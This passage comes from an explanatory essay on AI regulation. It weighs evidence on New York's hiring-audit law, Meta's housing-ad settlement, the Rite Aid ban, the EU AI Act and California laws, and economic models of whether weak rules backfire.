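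Few employers published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 5 percent had posted an audit.

Many of the others may have been within the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. The researchers call this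 "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An employer with a bad result also had a reason to hide it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and losing that case could cost far more than the city's fines, which are at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

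Audits were still rare by November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Over 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all such software. Most of the audits showed no breach of the four-fifths rule, but their ratios excluded the many applicants who had not stated their race or sex.

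Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women get through, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 100 applicants didn't say whether they were men or women, and 30 of them got through. If all 100 were women, the true rate for women is 72 out of 200, and the ratio falls to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing answers could often have hidden a breach like this.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. That department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the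 comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

Nobody knows whether New York's law reduced discrimination, because the published audits are too few and too selective to show a trend. Disclosure may still be useful under other conditions. Face analysis products improved rapidly after Raji and Buolamwini's audits, but those audits tested rival products on the same photographs and named the companies in the results. New York's employers chose whether to publish their audits, and the city kept no central collection for comparing them.

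### The Facebook settlement

The best evidence that a rule reduced bias comes from a case against one company, Meta. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over discrimination in housing advertisements and settled the same day. The Justice Department (2022) alleged that both Meta's targeting options and its delivery software broke fair-housing law, which Meta denied. The settlement required Meta to change the software that had skewed audiences in the experiments by Ali and colleagues.

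An earlier settlement, in 2019, had restricted the information that advertisers could use to choose an audience. A later audit still found demographic bias in Meta's audience tools. The 2022 settlement dealt with the result instead. Meta had to bring the people who saw a housing advertisement closer to the people who could have seen it. The measure, called variance, is

V = ½ Σ |e − d|,

where e is a group's share of all the advertisements that Facebook recently showed to the people the advertiser had targeted, d is its share of the showings of this advertisement, and the sum runs over all the groups. If men and women each had a share of 50 percent but the advertisement went 40 percent to men and 60 percent to women, V would be ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. For advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep the variance by race at or below 10 percent for 81 percent of them, and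 the variance by sex at or below 10 percent for about 92 percent.

Meta met these targets with software that measures the variance while an advertisement is running and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to correct it. An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviewed the figures every four months, and a court oversaw the settlement. Meta chose and paid Guidehouse, subject to the government's consent. Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic but had little way to check the underlying data.

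Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran pairs of identical advertisements and declared one of each pair to be for housing, which switched the correction on. The advertisements were really for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, because advertisers have to declare real housing advertisements. In all 18 comparisons, the variance by race was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of them, it was below 5 percent with the correction. The variance by sex was usually small even without the correction.

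Part of this success comes from how it was measured. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for e, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. Still, advertisements that normally reached very different audiences reached similar ones when the correction was on, as the settlement intended.

Meta also voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested this with the hair-product advertisement, which the uncorrected software showed mostly to Black users. They estimated that the correct share of Black users was about 42 percent.

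| How the researchers declared the advertisement | Black share of its audience |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Jobs or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This comparison holds the company, its controlling shareholder and the advertisement constant. The correction worked well where a court could enforce a numerical target and barely worked where Meta had adopted it only voluntarily. The comparison rests on a single advertisement that ran three times in each category, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is wide. It is the most direct evidence available that an enforced rule can change a profit-seeking company's conduct without a change of owner.

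The settlement also had gaps. It counted how often Facebook showed an advertisement, not how many people saw it. Showing an advertisement for a flat to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times would count as equal. It also gave every advertisement the same weight, however large its audience. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings. Meta could in theory have met the 81 percent target by correcting only the smaller advertisements, leaving most showings uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not claim that it did.

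Advertisements with the correction also reached 10 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw it less. This hurt advertisers and people who might have wanted to see the advertisements, but not Meta. The harm was avoidable, because an alternative the researchers tried, based on splitting each advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group for less money.

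Meta paid a trivial fine of $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the most the law then allowed. The pressure came from the court's oversight. When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that this oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Repeating the experiment after that date would show whether the improvement lasts without it.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states may provide a second test, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on children.

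### The order against Rite Aid

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The commission alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the company's software had wrongly matched thousands of customers with suspected shoplifters, and that Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy before using it. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the photographs it had collected and any software built from them, but did not impose a fine.

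Compliance with a ban is easy to check, but this one came late. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. It closed its last stores in 2025. Its conduct therefore cannot show what the ban achieved. The order may have made other retailers more careful, but no one has measured this.

### General AI laws in late 2026

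Laws that apply to AI companies in general are newer, and several of their main requirements have only just begun to apply. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, and the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission was not due to gain the power to fine these companies until August 2026.

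The Act's rules for hiring software, which include checking training data for bias and having people oversee the results, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too short to judge their effect on applicants.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any of these companies. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar safety and reporting duties on developers of that size from January 2027, according to GLACIS, a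 company that sells compliance tools.

Two states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires providers to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar precautions against suicide and, for children, breaks and protection from sexual material. It also lets people who are harmed sue. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have barred reward techniques that encourage excessive use. Of the bill's provisions, it came closest to addressing the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found.

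Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s after California passed its law but before the law took effect. The law did not require such a ban.

### Fuller frameworks and Mistral's low score

The AI Safety Index contains evidence for both sides of the argument about regulation. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law seems to have prompted this. But Mistral, the only European company in the index, came last of nine, which looks like a failure of the world's most ambitious AI law.

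The frameworks are weak evidence because companies had other reasons to write them. Many had promised to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, when most such measures were still voluntary. The Future of Life Institute also found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a launch. At OpenAI, senior managers could overrule the company's safety advisory group.

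SB 53 may discourage strong promises. A company has to follow the framework it publishes, so a careful lawyer will advise it to make modest promises. The company can also change its framework if it explains why. This could be one reason companies weakened their pledges to pause while their frameworks grew longer, although competition explains the weaker pledges at least as well.

Mistral's score is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect, because the Act covers any company that sells its models in Europe, wherever its head office is. The American developers at the top of the index offer their models there and have the same duties. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Commission was due to gain the power to impose fines. Mistral had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign, yet Meta ranked fourth.

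None of the three Chinese developers in the index had published a full safety framework, yet all three scored higher than Mistral. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected China's regulations and not the companies' own efforts. This suggests that rules can raise a company's grade even when it takes no initiative, but it does not show that the rules prevented harm.

### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

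Some economists warn that a badly placed rule can be worse than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for one use, such as hiring. Customers pay more for a safer product. The firms agree how to split the revenue, then the developer does some safety work and the specialist adds more.

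In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the work it does. In an invented example, each unit of safety brings in 10, which two firms split equally, and w units of work cost w². Each firm works until the cost of additional work reaches 5 per unit, its share of the revenue from each unit. This happens at 2.5 units each, so the final level of safety is 5. Total revenue is 50, and each firm keeps 25 − 6.25 = 18.75.

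Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 4. The product's safety falls from 5 to 4, because the developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the law will make the specialist do it. The developer collects half of 40 and spends nothing, so it keeps 20. The specialist also collects 20 but spends 16, leaving it with 4, which is still better than giving up the business.

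| Rule | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Specialist's product must reach 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 3 and the final product 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 21 |

As the last row shows, if the regulator sets a high enough standard for both the developer and the specialist, the product becomes safer and both firms earn more than they would without a rule. Each would like the other to do more safety work, and the rule guarantees it. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule for specialists alone can make the product less safe in a wide range of cases, provided that, without the rule, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit.

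In Tsoy's travel-agency model, by contrast, a minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots never reduces the provider's safety work, and a standard above the level the agencies would have chosen makes the chatbots safer. Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the provider does its safety work before negotiating its fee. If it leaves the agencies with more work, they gain less from using its AI model and pay a lower fee. The developer in the table, however, receives half the revenue no matter how much work it leaves to the specialist.

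Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on whether the developer has already fixed its share of the revenue. If it has, it can safely do less, but if it still has to negotiate with its customers, doing less would hurt it. Even in Tsoy's model, a very strict standard can lead agencies to give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which is doubtful given New York's experience.

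Neither model has been tested against real data. Local Law 144 resembles the case that worries Laufer and colleagues, because it places duties on employers, most of whom rent their software from a supplier. But the law sets no minimum standard that a supplier could leave the employer to meet, so its failures are not an example of this effect.

### Compliance costs and lobbying

Rules can also strengthen the largest firms, because small firms have fewer customers over which to spread the cost of an audit or a safety framework. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the largest ones,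 and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

Most of that change had faded by the end of the year, though not among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Rules can therefore entrench large firms, but the effect doesn't always last. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as California and New York did with their $500 million threshold. But a small company can release a dangerous model too, and Character.AI was never among the largest firms. If monopolies do deploy more harmful systems, a rule that entrenches large firms could undo some of its own benefit. In several of the economic models, however, firms are more careful when they have fewer rivals, which makes this less of a worry.

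Companies also help write the rules. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped New York's narrow definition of a hiring tool and helped keep characteristics such as age and disability out of the audits. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, Mistral's chief executive argued publicly that it should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. The Future of Life Institute finds that the positions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on legislation do not match their leaders' reassuring statements about safety.

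Lobbying is a good reason to judge a law by its results rather than its title, but a negotiated rule can still work. The targets for housing advertisements needed Meta's agreement, and the correction still worked. Meta may have influenced what the targets left out, such as the number of people reached and the cost to advertisers, but the public record doesn't show who proposed those terms.

### Competition law and joint restraint

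Rivals that fear a race could agree to slow down, but US competition law makes this risky. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that an industry cannot justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition is harmful.

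Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that month. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The subscribers would have to show that there was an agreement, since executives can share an opinion without making one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. An exemption could protect an honest agreement to test models for longer, but it could also protect an agreement to keep prices high and newcomers out.

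The lawsuit is a stronger argument against private agreements than against regulation. A law that makes every developer run the same tests requires no agreement between rivals, so companies that obey it face little legal risk under competition law. Such a law also solves the problem in Choi and colleagues' launch model, where each firm would wait if it could rely on the other to wait. But a national law cannot bind developers that operate entirely abroad, which is why the American companies want any pause to include China.

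### What the effective rule had in common with others

Only the Facebook settlement has a measured effect on bias, so there aren't enough successful rules to generalize from. Comparing the settlement with the weaker rules still helps narrow down what made the difference.

| Rule | Numerical target for the outcome | Regular outside checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No | No | None |
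| New York's bias audits | No | Few, and poor | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Facebook's housing advertisements | Yes | Every four months | $115,054, then court oversight |
| Facebook's job and credit advertisements | None published | No | None |

The housing rule stands out for its target and checks rather than the size of its fine, since an employer in New York could in theory owe more in three months than Meta paid. Meta risked a return to court if it missed its targets, and a company of its size would take that more seriously than another fine of $115,054. The evidence for a measurable target and an active enforcer is therefore clearer than the evidence for large fines.

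A target also limits what a rule can achieve. The settlement with Meta measured the mix of people who saw housing advertisements. Meta corrected that mix, but fewer people saw the advertisements and advertisers paid more, neither of which the settlement measured. Private ambulance companies in Stockholm similarly did well on response times but worse on survival. Regulators can write such a target for a known bias in a narrow task, but nobody has yet written one for everything a general-purpose chatbot might say to a person in distress.
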